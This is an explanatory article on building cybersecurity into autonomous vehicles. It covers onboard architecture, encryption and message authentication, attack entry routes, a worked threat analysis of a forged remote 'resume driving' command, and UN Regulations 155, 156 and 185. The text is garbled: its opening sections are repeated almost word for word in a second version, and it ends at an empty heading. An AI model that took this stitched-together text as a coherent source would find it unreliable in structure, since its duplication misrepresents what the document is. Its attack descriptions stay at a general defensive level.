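# Cybersecurity designed into autonomous vehicles: fail-safe operation, end-to-end encryption and limited reliance on the cloud

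## The parts of an autonomous vehicle and the ways an attacker can reach them

An autonomous vehicle can make a trip with nobody controlling it. The onboard hardware and software that do the driving are called the automated driving system, or ADS. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system can drive anywhere. Robotaxis and driverless trucks are at Level 4, which means they drive themselves within a set area and range of conditions, and must bring themselves to a safe stop if something breaks, without waiting for a human. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles giving over 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

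An autonomous vehicle is a networked computer that controls a motor and brakes. Vehicle cybersecurity means protecting the vehicle's electronics and the functions they run against deliberate interference. Security by design means deriving security requirements from expected attacks before anyone builds the system, then testing the system against those requirements throughout its life. Following the vehicle through about a second of driving helps show what an attacker could target.

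### One moment of driving

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h past a row of parked cars when a child steps out between two of them. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, used a similar example to make the point that milliseconds matter when he explained his company's software in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

Three kinds of sensor pick up the child. Cameras supply colour and detail, lidar times the return of laser pulses to measure distance, and radar measures position and speed even in rain or fog. An older safety report (Waymo, 2020) divides the next steps into perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns the raw signals into a list of objects, each with a type, speed and heading. Prediction estimates where each object will go next. A pedestrian, for example, is slower than a cyclist but can change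 direction more suddenly. The planner then picks a path and a speed, in this case hard braking and perhaps a swerve.

Newer software links these stages more closely. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. Waymo (2026) still described this split in August 2026. Both components feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path, and a separate onboard check tests that path. The largest versions of these models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller copies for the onboard computer.

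To follow the chosen path, the vehicle sends messages over its onboard network to electronic control units, the small computers that run the brakes, steering and motor. *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues) uses a simplified layout in which a central computer connects by Ethernet to a few zone controllers, and these connect to the control units, often over a Controller Area Network (CAN) bus. A CAN bus is a shared wire on which every attached device receives every message. It has no built-in way to check who sent a message, so an attached device can impersonate the engine controller by using its identifier.

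In connected cars generally, a cellular modem unit called the telematics box connects to remote servers over 4G or 5G, to phones over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and to the car's control units over CAN. Because it connects to both the internet and the wiring that leads to the brakes, designers have to decide how much may pass between them. Waymo said on an undated public page that its vehicles are designed to isolate the onboard maps and the computer that determines the vehicle's movements from the wireless systems.

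The cellular link connects the vehicles to the backend, the operator's servers, which are usually hosted in the cloud. The backend and the vehicles exchange data and commands, including software updates, trip requests and remote assistance. In remote assistance, a distant person gives advice and the ADS decides whether and how to follow it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend; the car keeps driving while it waits for the answer. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, describes a similar system for the company's trucks. Aurora's remote specialists can only make suggestions, and the truck acts on one only if it can find a safe way to do so. In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person steers, brakes or accelerates directly. Tesla said in its own letter to Markey that it reserved remote driving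 for rare recoveries, with a speed cap of 10 mph.

None of these people could respond in time to help the child. Waymo puts the median one-way delay to its assistants at about 150 milliseconds within the United States and 250 milliseconds to centres abroad. At 50 km/h a car covers nearly 14 metres a second, so it travels roughly 4 to 7 metres during the round trip alone. An assistant then needs seconds more to look at the picture and give a considered answer. The car therefore has to handle emergency braking on board, with or without a connection.

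### Four properties worth protecting

Security engineers describe the damage an attack can do in terms of a few properties. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data. It is lost if a stranger gets into a robotaxi company's trip records and works out where a passenger lives. Integrity means that nobody has altered data or software without permission. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (Higgins, Jha et al., 2025) gives the example of an attacker who edits the image-recognition code so that red traffic lights register as green.

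Authenticity means that a message really comes from its apparent sender. A reroute order that appears to come from the operator but was sent by someone else is not authentic, even if it arrives unaltered. Many textbooks treat authenticity as part of integrity, as do Higgins and colleagues. Availability means that a function works when it is needed. A device that floods the CAN bus with junk can block a braking message without leaking any secret or changing any message.

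The argument for weighting integrity and availability above confidentiality in an autonomous vehicle is that a failure of either can cause a collision. In an office, a leak is often the greater concern, because staff can recover from a file server failure by restoring the previous day's copy and lose only an afternoon. In a moving vehicle, a false value can reach the brakes within a fraction of a second, and no backup can undo a collision. Engineers also can't simply switch the driving computer off at the first sign of trouble, because a vehicle at speed is safe only once something has steered it to a stop.

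Official rules are at least compatible with ranking safety above confidentiality. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the vehicle-security regulation of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), lists possible effects of an attack for manufacturers to consider. The list begins with unsafe operation and failed functions, and loss of confidentiality comes sixth, though UNECE does not present the list as a ranking. Confidentiality also matters indirectly to safety, because the secrets in a vehicle include the cryptographic keys that protect everything else.

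### The basic cryptographic tools

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In symmetric encryption, both ends share one secret key. In public-key encryption, each party has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to that party, and a private key, which only that party holds and uses to decrypt them. In end-to-end encryption, only the two intended endpoints can decrypt the message, so no network or server between them can read it. Encryption alone protects confidentiality but doesn't always reveal tampering. With some methods, an attacker who can't read an encrypted message can still flip bits in it, and the receiver will decrypt the altered version without detecting the change.

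Detecting changes takes a message authentication code, or MAC. The sender feeds the message and a shared secret key into a function and attaches the result, a short tag:

tag = MAC(key, message)

The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. MACs are quick to compute, which suits small onboard controllers. But anyone who can check a tag can also forge one, because both tasks use the same key.

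With a digital signature, the sender signs with a private key and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. This suits software updates because one company can sign an update for thousands of vehicles to check, and a thief who takes a vehicle apart finds only the public key, which cannot sign anything. A certificate establishes whose public key the vehicle has. It is a statement that a given key belongs to a given party, signed by an authority the vehicle already trusts. In mutual authentication, each end of a connection proves its identity to the other with keys, usually backed by certificates. Vehicles tend to need several certificate authorities because, as Hamad and colleagues point out, the hardware, software and cloud services often come from different companies that each want to do their own checking.

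These tools leave some gaps. In a replay attack, an attacker records a valid message and sends it again, and the tag or signature will still verify unless the message also carries a counter or a time. An attacker who steals a private signing key can make false data look genuine. Cryptography also cannot get a message through a jammed radio channel.

### Entry routes

UNECE's regulation includes a long annex of threats that manufacturers must consider. Most of them come down to seven ways in.

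| Route | Where an attacker starts | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Diagnostic port, USB socket, added or swapped hardware | Onboard messages, stored keys, brake or airbag settings |
| Short-range radio | Keyless entry, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi | Door locks and starting; other onboard systems if separation is poor |
| Cellular link | The modem and the traffic it carries | Commands and data on their way; the connection itself |
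| Backend | Servers, staff accounts, phone apps | Any function the servers can command, in many vehicles at once; stored records |
| Update channel | Update servers, signing keys | Any updatable software, including the ADS; delivery of urgent repairs |
| Suppliers | Parts, software libraries, outside cloud services | Whatever the part or service does, sometimes before the vehicle is sold |
| Sensors | Light, sound, radio signals or objects near the vehicle | The ADS's picture of the road and of its own position |

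*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports 649 distinct flaws, each confirmed by reproducing it on real vehicles. The flaws came from eight hacking contests in China, which covered 48 vehicles from 19 manufacturers, and from reports that researchers submitted separately. Cloud platforms accounted for 245 of the flaws, or 37.8%, and infotainment systems for 32.0%. The telematics box had about 28. The most common type was poor authorisation, with 236 cases, including 75 weak passwords. Each vehicle connected to an average of 5.1 cloud platforms, which partly explains why so many of the flaws were found there.

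The contest cars were at Levels 1 to 3, mostly Level 2, so they had human drivers, owners' phone apps and infotainment screens that a robotaxi may lack or lock down. The number of flaws also doesn't show how dangerous they were, and many in the infotainment systems could affect little beyond the screen. No flaws were counted under sensors, but the study covered only software and contestants had about fifteen days, so I would not expect sensors themselves to be free of flaws. The finding that at least half of the flaws lay outside the vehicle or in its radio and network connections still applies to driverless fleets.

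## The parts of an autonomous vehicle and the ways an attacker can reach them

An autonomous vehicle can make a trip with nobody controlling it. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the onboard hardware and software that does the driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5, where the system can drive anywhere. Robotaxis and driverless trucks are at Level 4, which means they drive themselves within a set area and range of conditions and, if something breaks, must stop safely without waiting for a human. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles giving over 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

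An autonomous vehicle is a networked computer that controls a motor and brakes. Vehicle cybersecurity means protecting the vehicle's electronics, and the functions they run, from deliberate interference. Security by design means deriving security requirements from expected attacks before building the system, then testing the system against those requirements throughout its life. Following a second or so of driving helps show what an attacker could target.

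### One moment of driving

Suppose a child steps out between two parked cars as a robotaxi passes at 50 km/h. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, used a similar example in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* to explain his company's software and make the point that milliseconds matter.

Cameras supply colour and detail, lidar times the return of laser pulses to measure distance, and radar detects objects and measures their speed, even in rain or fog. An older safety report from Waymo (2020) divides the processing of this data into perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns the raw signals into a list of objects with a type, speed and heading for each. Prediction estimates where each object will go next, taking into account, for example, that a pedestrian is slower than a cyclist but can change direction more suddenly.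 The planner then picks a path and a speed, which may mean braking hard and perhaps swerving.

Newer software ties these stages more closely together. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model that interprets odd scenes, such as a burning vehicle on a road where the lanes are technically clear. Waymo (2026) still described this split in August 2026. Both components feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path, which a separate onboard component checks. The largest versions of these models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones for the onboard computer.

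To follow the chosen path, the vehicle sends messages over its onboard network to electronic control units, the small computers that run the brakes, steering and motor. *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, by Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues, uses a simplified layout in which a central computer connects by Ethernet to a few zone controllers, and these connect to the control units, often over a CAN bus (Controller Area Network). A CAN bus is a shared wire on which every attached device receives every message. It has no built-in way to check who sent a message, so a device that uses the engine controller's identifier passes for the engine controller.

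In connected cars generally, a cellular modem unit called the telematics box connects to remote servers over 4G or 5G, to phones over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and to the vehicle's control units over CAN. Because the box is connected to both the internet and the wiring that leads to the brakes, designers have to decide how much data may pass between them. On an undated public page, Waymo described a design that isolates the wireless systems from the onboard maps and the computer that determines the vehicle's movements.

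The cellular link connects the vehicles to the backend, the operator's servers, which are usually hosted in the cloud. The backend exchanges data and commands with the vehicles, including software updates and trip requests. The same link carries remote assistance, in which a distant person gives advice and the ADS decides whether and how to follow it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) says the car keeps driving while it waits for an answer. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told US Senator Edward Markey that the trucking company's remote specialists can only make suggestions, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person steers, brakes or accelerates directly. Tesla, in its own letter to Markey, reserved this for rare recoveries, with a speed cap of 10 mph.

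None of these remote assistants could react in time to help the child. Waymo puts the median one-way delay to its assistants at about 150 milliseconds within the United States and 250 milliseconds to centres abroad. At 50 km/h, a car travels roughly 4 to 7 metres during the round trip alone, before anyone has looked at the picture, and a considered answer takes seconds. The car therefore has to handle emergency braking on board, with or without a connection.

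### Four properties worth protecting

Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the data. A stranger breaches it by getting into a robotaxi company's trip records and working out where a passenger lives. Integrity means that nobody has altered data or software without permission. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (Higgins, Jha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who edits the image-recognition code so that red traffic lights register as green.

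Authenticity means that a message really comes from its apparent sender. A reroute order that appears to come from the operator but was sent by someone else is not authentic, even if every bit arrives as sent. Many textbooks treat authenticity as part of integrity, as Higgins and colleagues do. Availability means that a function works when the vehicle needs it. A device that floods the CAN bus with junk can block a braking message without leaking a secret or changing any message.

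There is reason to weight integrity and availability above confidentiality in an autonomous vehicle. A false value can reach the brakes within a fraction of a second, and a collision cannot be undone. Engineers also can't simply switch off the driving computer at the first sign of trouble, because a moving vehicle is only safe once something has steered it to a stop. In an office, a leak is often the greater concern, since staff can recover from a file server failure by restoring yesterday's copy and lose only an afternoon.

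Official rules are at least compatible with it. The vehicle-security regulation of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), lists possible effects of an attack for manufacturers to consider. Unsafe operation and vehicle functions that stop working come first, and leaked or missing data comes further down, though UNECE does not present the order as a ranking. Confidentiality also affects safety indirectly, because the secrets in a vehicle include the keys that protect everything else.

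### The basic cryptographic tools

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In symmetric encryption, both ends share one secret key. In public-key encryption, each party has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and a private key that only they hold and use to decrypt those messages. In end-to-end encryption, only the two intended endpoints can decrypt the message, so no network or server between them can read it. Encryption by itself protects little beyond confidentiality. With some methods, an attacker who can't read an encrypted message can still flip bits in it, and the receiver will decrypt the altered version without noticing.

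Detecting changes takes a message authentication code, or MAC. The sender feeds the message and a shared secret key into a function and attaches the result, a short tag:

tag = MAC(key, message)

The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. MACs are quick to compute, so they suit small onboard controllers. But anyone who can check a tag can also forge one, because both tasks use the same key.

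With a digital signature, the sender signs with a private key and anybody can verify the signature with the matching public key. This suits software updates because one company signs them and thousands of vehicles check them. A thief who takes a vehicle apart finds only a public key, which cannot sign anything. The vehicle still has to know whose public key it holds. It learns this from a certificate, which states that a given key belongs to a given party and is signed by an authority the vehicle already trusts. When each end of a connection uses cryptographic keys to prove its identity to the other, the process is called mutual authentication. Vehicles tend to need several trusted authorities because, as Hamad and colleagues point out, the hardware, software and cloud services often come from different companies that may each want to do their own checking.

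These tools do not stop every attack. An attacker can record a valid message and send it again (a replay attack), and the tag or signature will still verify unless it also covers a counter or timestamp. An attacker who steals a private signing key can sign false data that passes verification. None of these tools can get a message through a jammed radio channel.

### Entry routes

The annex to UNECE's regulation sets out dozens of threats. Most of them come down to seven ways in.

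| Route | Where an attacker starts | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Diagnostic port, USB socket, added or swapped hardware | Onboard messages, stored keys, brake or airbag settings |
| Short-range radio | Keyless entry, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi | Door locks and starting; other onboard systems if separation is poor |
| Cellular link | The modem and the traffic it carries | Commands and data on their way; the connection itself |
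| Backend | Servers, staff accounts, phone apps | Any function the servers can command, in many vehicles at once; stored records |
| Update channel | Update servers, signing keys | Any updatable software, including the ADS; delivery of urgent repairs |
| Suppliers | Parts, software libraries, outside cloud services | Whatever the part or service does, sometimes before the vehicle reaches the road |
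| Sensors | Light, radio signals or objects near the vehicle | The ADS's picture of the road and of its own position |

*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports 649 distinct flaws, all confirmed by testing on real vehicles. The team ran eight hacking contests in China on 48 vehicles from 19 manufacturers and added reports that researchers sent in separately. Cloud platforms accounted for 245 of the flaws, or 37.8%, partly because each vehicle connected to 5.1 such platforms on average. Infotainment systems accounted for 32.0%, and the telematics box had about 28. The most common type was poor authorisation, with 236 cases, including 75 weak passwords.

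These counts may not carry over to driverless vehicles, because the contest cars were at Levels 1 to 3, mostly Level 2, and so had human drivers. Most also had phone apps that let owners unlock the car or start functions remotely. The counts don't measure danger either, since one flaw in a server that commands a fleet could matter more than fifty in the passengers' screens. The contests recorded no sensor flaws, which probably reflects their format (about fifteen days each, software flaws only) more than the security of sensors. Still, half of the flaws were in systems outside the vehicle, and a driverless fleet relies on such systems at least as heavily as the contest cars do.

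Some attacks bypass cryptography without breaking it. Car thieves exploit keyless entry by relaying genuine radio messages between a car and a distant key. Hamad and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers drove off in a car whose key was several hundred metres away. Sensors have a similar weakness because their inputs, such as the light entering a camera, carry no cryptographic signature. The usual defence is to compare sensors with one another. Higgins and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows how the measurements relate can fake a consistent set, though this often requires deceiving several sensors at once. False or jammed satellite signals can misroute or immobilise a vehicle, according to *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). They should matter less to a vehicle that finds its position by matching sensor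 data to stored maps, as in the design described in Waymo's safety report.

Attackers can also reach a vehicle through its suppliers, a route that is harder to define. Haque, Erfan and colleagues (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace the software from open-source libraries and commercial modules through in-house code and build tools to update distribution and cloud services. A bad component at any point can cause errors that spread from perception into planning and control. *Connected and Exposed* (2025) adds plug-in telematics devices and infotainment modules as carriers of malicious code. An attack can combine routes, as in the 2015 Jeep demonstration, where researchers reached the controls through the infotainment system.

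### What changes when nobody is driving

If cruise control malfunctions in an ordinary car, the driver can brake. Hamad and colleagues say security is so critical in autonomous systems because no driver is there to compensate for malfunctions in real time. Drivers were already an imperfect safeguard. When Waymo tested a system in 2012 that needed a driver to take over at a moment's notice, people trusted it too much and stopped watching the road carefully. Even an inattentive driver can sometimes intervene in time, but a robotaxi passenger in the back seat can't, and a driverless truck may have nobody in the cab, so the vehicle has to detect and handle the problem itself.

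The other change is scale, because vehicles in a fleet tend to run the same software and take commands from the same backend. A flaw in one vehicle is therefore likely to exist in all of them, and the update channel used to repair the fleet could also deliver a bad program to it. Waymo described releasing new software to a few vehicles first and then gradually to more, which limits the reach of a bad update if somebody notices the problem in time. Commands from the backend have no such delay unless designers add one.

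In a February 2026 letter to seven companies, Senator Markey warned that hostile actors who seized an overseas assistance centre might gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", according to the text reproduced in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026). His concern does not rest on an actual incident, and it applies to some designs more than others. Aurora's specialists, for example, have no steering or brake controls that an intruder could take over. But an intruder who only wants to block streets does not need to steer. Even without an intruder, a power cut in San Francisco led to a backlog of confirmation requests from Waymo's vehicles and slow replies, according to an update quoted by Stanford CIS, Stanford's internet law centre.

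### Three design principles and two kinds of cloud backup

Fail-safe operation means that when something fails, the vehicle ends up in a state of acceptably low danger. For a road vehicle this usually means a controlled stop, and engineers call the stable, stopped state a minimal risk condition. End-to-end encryption prevents anyone between the vehicle and its operator from reading the messages they exchange, and adding authentication lets the recipient detect tampering. Limited reliance on the cloud means that the vehicle can drive, or at least stop safely, without help from the backend. Interiano wrote that Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if no specialist answers their request, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

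Each principle addresses a risk that the others don't. Encryption cannot guarantee that a message arrives, so the vehicle needs a safe way to respond when messages stop. It also cannot protect against an attacker who controls the backend, because the backend is often one of the two endpoints and holds valid keys. The damage then depends on how much the vehicle lets the backend control.

The term "cloud backup" can confuse this last point because it has two meanings. It can mean remote software or a remote person who takes over some decisions when the onboard system is stuck, or it can mean stored copies of data such as trip logs, maps and sensor recordings. UNECE lists a separate threat for each: an attack that stops backend services on which vehicles rely, and the loss of information held by a cloud provider. An operator can upload a trip log an hour late without affecting how the vehicle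 drives, but a vehicle that depends on the cloud for its next manoeuvre may not be able to wait even a second.

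## Deriving security requirements before the vehicle is built

Engineers can decide how much control to give the backend before they choose a chip or write any driving code. They usually do this with a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The car industry's main reference for TARA is ISO/SAE 21434, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International published in 2021. In a TARA, a team lists what an attacker could damage and how, rates the severity and feasibility of each attack, and writes testable requirements.

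Governments were asking for something similar before the standard existed. In August 2017, the UK's Department for Transport gave carmakers eight cybersecurity principles, which covered supplier risks and designing vehicles to respond properly when their defences fail. RAND's *Ensuring Cybersecurity Is Vital for a Driverless Future* (2018) described them as a shift from reacting to problems towards influencing vehicles before the public uses them.

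### A forged "resume driving" message

Suppose a robotaxi stops because firefighters are working in the road ahead and requests remote assistance. Once the firefighters have packed up, an assistant clicks a button and the backend sends the message "resume driving". The team wants to know what happens if someone else sends that message or it arrives too early.

In the first draft of the design, the message carries a MAC but no counter or timestamp, any assistant's account can send it, and the vehicle moves off as soon as the message arrives. This design and its ratings are hypothetical, but the rating scales are examples from the annexes of ISO/SAE 21434.

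The team starts with the assets, meaning anything that could lead to harm if it lost a property such as authenticity or availability. These include the resume message, the key used to compute its MAC, the assistants' accounts and the function that holds the vehicle still. The team then lists damage scenarios, which describe the harm but not the attacker. In one, the vehicle moves off while a firefighter is kneeling in front of it. In another, it stays put after the firefighters have left and blocks an ambulance.

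Each damage scenario gets separate impact ratings for safety, finances, operation and privacy, on a scale of negligible, moderate, major and severe. Life-threatening injuries count as severe, which is a fair rating for the firefighter even though the vehicle would be moving slowly. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The ambulance is harder to rate because the harm falls on a patient elsewhere and depends on whether the crew can find another route.

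A threat scenario connects an asset to the damage. Here, an attacker forges or replays the resume message, and the vehicle moves while people are still in the road. The annex to UN Regulation 155 is a useful checklist of threats, which includes impersonation, replay, staff who abuse their access to the backend, and tampering with functions that operate vehicle systems remotely.

The team then works out the attack paths, the ways someone could carry out the threat. One of the standard's methods gives each path points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it would take, so more points mean a harder attack. A total of up to 13 counts as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low.

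| Attack path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse a stolen assistant account | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 | High |
| Replay a recorded message over the radio link | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 21 | Low |
| Add a device to the onboard network | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 25 | Very low |

A matrix combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, and companies can choose their own matrix. In the standard's example, a severe impact gives a risk of 5 at high feasibility, 3 at low and 2 at very low. The team uses the feasibility of the easiest attack path, so the forged resume message gets a 5.

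A counter in this message would stop replays over the radio link, but the risk would still be 5, because a thief with an assistant's account can get the backend to produce a genuine message with a valid tag. An engineer told to secure the message would probably think of the radio link first.

The standard allows four treatments: avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or retain it. Avoiding it would mean removing the resume function and sending a person out to every stopped car, which would make it more likely that a car blocks an ambulance. Sharing it, for example through insurance, would not protect the firefighter. The team decides to reduce the risk and writes requirements, each with a pass-or-fail test for the vehicle.

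| Requirement | What it addresses | Test |
|---|---|---|
| While stopped, the vehicle issues a new random number every 30 seconds. It accepts only a signed message that names the vehicle and contains the latest number. | Replay | Resend recorded messages at the same stop, at a later stop and after a restart |
| The message only gives permission. The ADS moves off only if its own sensors show a clear path. | Any forged or mistaken message | Send a valid message with dummies kneeling, lying and half hidden in front of the vehicle |
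| At an emergency scene or after a collision, a second assistant must approve with a separate hardware key. | Stolen account | Try to release the vehicle with one account, and with the same account twice |
| The computer that holds the vehicle still checks the signature itself. | Device on the onboard network | Inject unsigned and wrongly signed messages behind the modem |
| Without a valid message, the vehicle stays stopped, shows hazard lights and lets authorised staff on site move it. | Lost or blocked message | Cut the link during a stop and time how long the lane stays blocked |

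With these requirements in place, the team rates the attack paths again. An attacker at the fire scene now needs two people's credentials and two hardware keys, which might raise the total for the stolen account from 8 to about 21 and lower the risk from 5 to 3. A cautious team would leave the impact rating at severe even though the ADS now checks for a clear path, because sensors can miss a person lying against the bumper. The team then either adds further protection or records why it accepts a risk of 3.

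The points are expert judgements, so the scores are not exact measurements, and a risk of 4 is not twice a risk of 2. The safety scale's highest rating, "severe", already applies to one person's death, so an attack that releases 500 vehicles rates no higher than an attack that releases one. EVITA, an earlier European research project, had a higher class for deaths involving several vehicles. A fleet operator that uses the newer scale has to address attacks on many vehicles some other way, for instance by limiting how many vehicles one account can release per minute.

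### Safety analysis of the same vehicle

Two safety standards also apply to the robotaxi that moves off towards the firefighter. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a memory error that changes "hold" to "release". ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but aren't good enough, such as a perception model that fails to recognise a kneeling person. The damage is the same as in the security analysis, so the safety and security teams can share one list of damage scenarios. The clear-path check helps against all of these causes, except where the check itself can't detect what is in the path.

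The safety and security methods differ in how they treat chance. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by how severe it is, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it matters, and whether the people involved could control it. Nobody is at the wheel of a robotaxi, so controllability usually gets the worst rating. A rare situation can justify a lower safety rating because a fault such as a memory error is no more likely to occur beside a fire engine than anywhere else. An attacker can wait until the vehicle is beside a fire engine, so rarity is a poor reason to lower a security rating.

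Redundancy has a similar problem. If two computers each fail once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. That calculation doesn't apply to an attack if both computers run the same software or trust the same stolen key, because the attacker can then make both fail together. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, and one of the more useful ways a security team can help them is to look for shared keys and code.

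Safety and security requirements sometimes conflict. A firefighter may need to immobilise a robotaxi within seconds, while a security engineer would want proof of the firefighter's identity first. One compromise is to require less proof to stop a vehicle than to start it. A physical control could let anyone beside the vehicle hold it in place, while releasing it would still require a signed message. A prankster could misuse that control, but only on one vehicle at a time and while standing next to it. A remote stop command needs stronger protection, because someone who gained control of it could block streets across a city.

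Brake messages on the onboard network cause another disagreement. Security engineers want the brake controller to discard any message with a wrong tag. But if a workshop has fitted a new controller with the wrong key, this rule will also block every genuine brake request. The vehicle can check its keys before it sets off, treat repeated failures on the road as a fault, and keep a separate way to brake to a stop. None of these measures is easy to add later if the first design had only one path to the brakes.

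Repairs also create conflict between security and safety, because security teams want to fix a known vulnerability within days while changes to driving software need new safety evidence. A paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, treats a retrained AI model as a new version of the system that must be validated again before a controlled update. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires companies to keep communication open between their safety and cybersecurity teams, but leaves companies to settle such disagreements case by case.

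### What the UN rules require

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary. The legal requirements come from UN Regulation 155, which applies in countries that use type approval, where an authority must approve a vehicle model before it can be sold. The regulation names ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of what approval staff should know about, so a manufacturer may use another method.

The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the set of processes by which it finds and treats risks. The certificate lasts up to three years and covers everything from development until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. Each vehicle type then needs its own approval. The manufacturer must assess the type's risks, including all the threats in the annex, then protect the vehicle against them and test the protections. The authority reads the documents and tests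 a vehicle. After approval, the manufacturer reports at least once a year on new attacks and whether its protections still work. The authority can withdraw the certificate if the response is inadequate.

A manufacturer could hardly omit replay or a corrupt insider from its analysis of the resume message, because UNECE requires authorities to refuse approval if the manufacturer ignores a listed threat. The regulation doesn't specify how high to rate those threats. It also allows a risk assessment to be made "during development phase or retrospectively", so a manufacturer can comply without having designed security in from the start.

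UN Regulation 156 applies the same pattern to software updates. The manufacturer must have a certified system for managing updates, protect them from tampering, and ensure that a failed update leaves the vehicle with its old software or in a safe state.

Neither regulation deals well with the stolen assistant account, the most feasible path in the example. Regulation 155 places duties on the manufacturer and makes it manage risks from suppliers, but the company that runs a robotaxi fleet may be the manufacturer's customer rather than its supplier. In September 2025, the UK proposed closing this gap, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2025). The UK's follow-up, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), warns that a vehicle could receive unauthorised requests from an operator that is under attack. The UK wants manufacturers to identify such risks and tell operators what minimum security they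 expect on the workstations that connect to an ADS. That would help, but building a vehicle that doesn't need to trust the operator's workstation would give stronger protection.

The newest UN rules cover automated driving itself. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a regulation for driverless automated driving systems (ADS), now numbered 185, on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles in service, record safety data on board and present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that the ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human.

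Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to both of those reports, it was expected to take effect within about a month of adoption, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries in the 1958 agreement on vehicle rules six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, about 30 January 2027.

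The regulation's fallback rules set out when a vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", its name for the minimal risk condition, but not how the vehicle gets there or where it should end up. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and could do so in its lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot. SAE International pointed out, in a comment listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that manufacturers must report a failure to reach this condition but not a stop in an unsafe place. A robotaxi that stops across the exit of a fire station could therefore count as having reached the condition.

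The regulation covers remote functions in less detail. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) counts 19 references to remote functions, but the regulation defines only remote termination, the power to end automated driving from a distance. Its definitions therefore don't cover a message that sets a stopped vehicle moving again. Under further guidance proposed on GlobalAutoRegs, "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing, and the ADS keeps performing the whole driving task during both. On that reading, the resume message can only be advice, as the second requirement in the example specifies.

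For cybersecurity, the new regulation relies on Regulation 155. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal on which incidents to report would include any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit but delete the phrase "ADS control channel manipulated". A forged "resume" message manipulates the control channel without necessarily compromising any control unit, so whether a manufacturer would have to report it might depend on how broadly an authority reads "threat". There is time to fix this, because the UN working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029 according to GlobalAutoRegs.

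The EU already had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

### The United States and China

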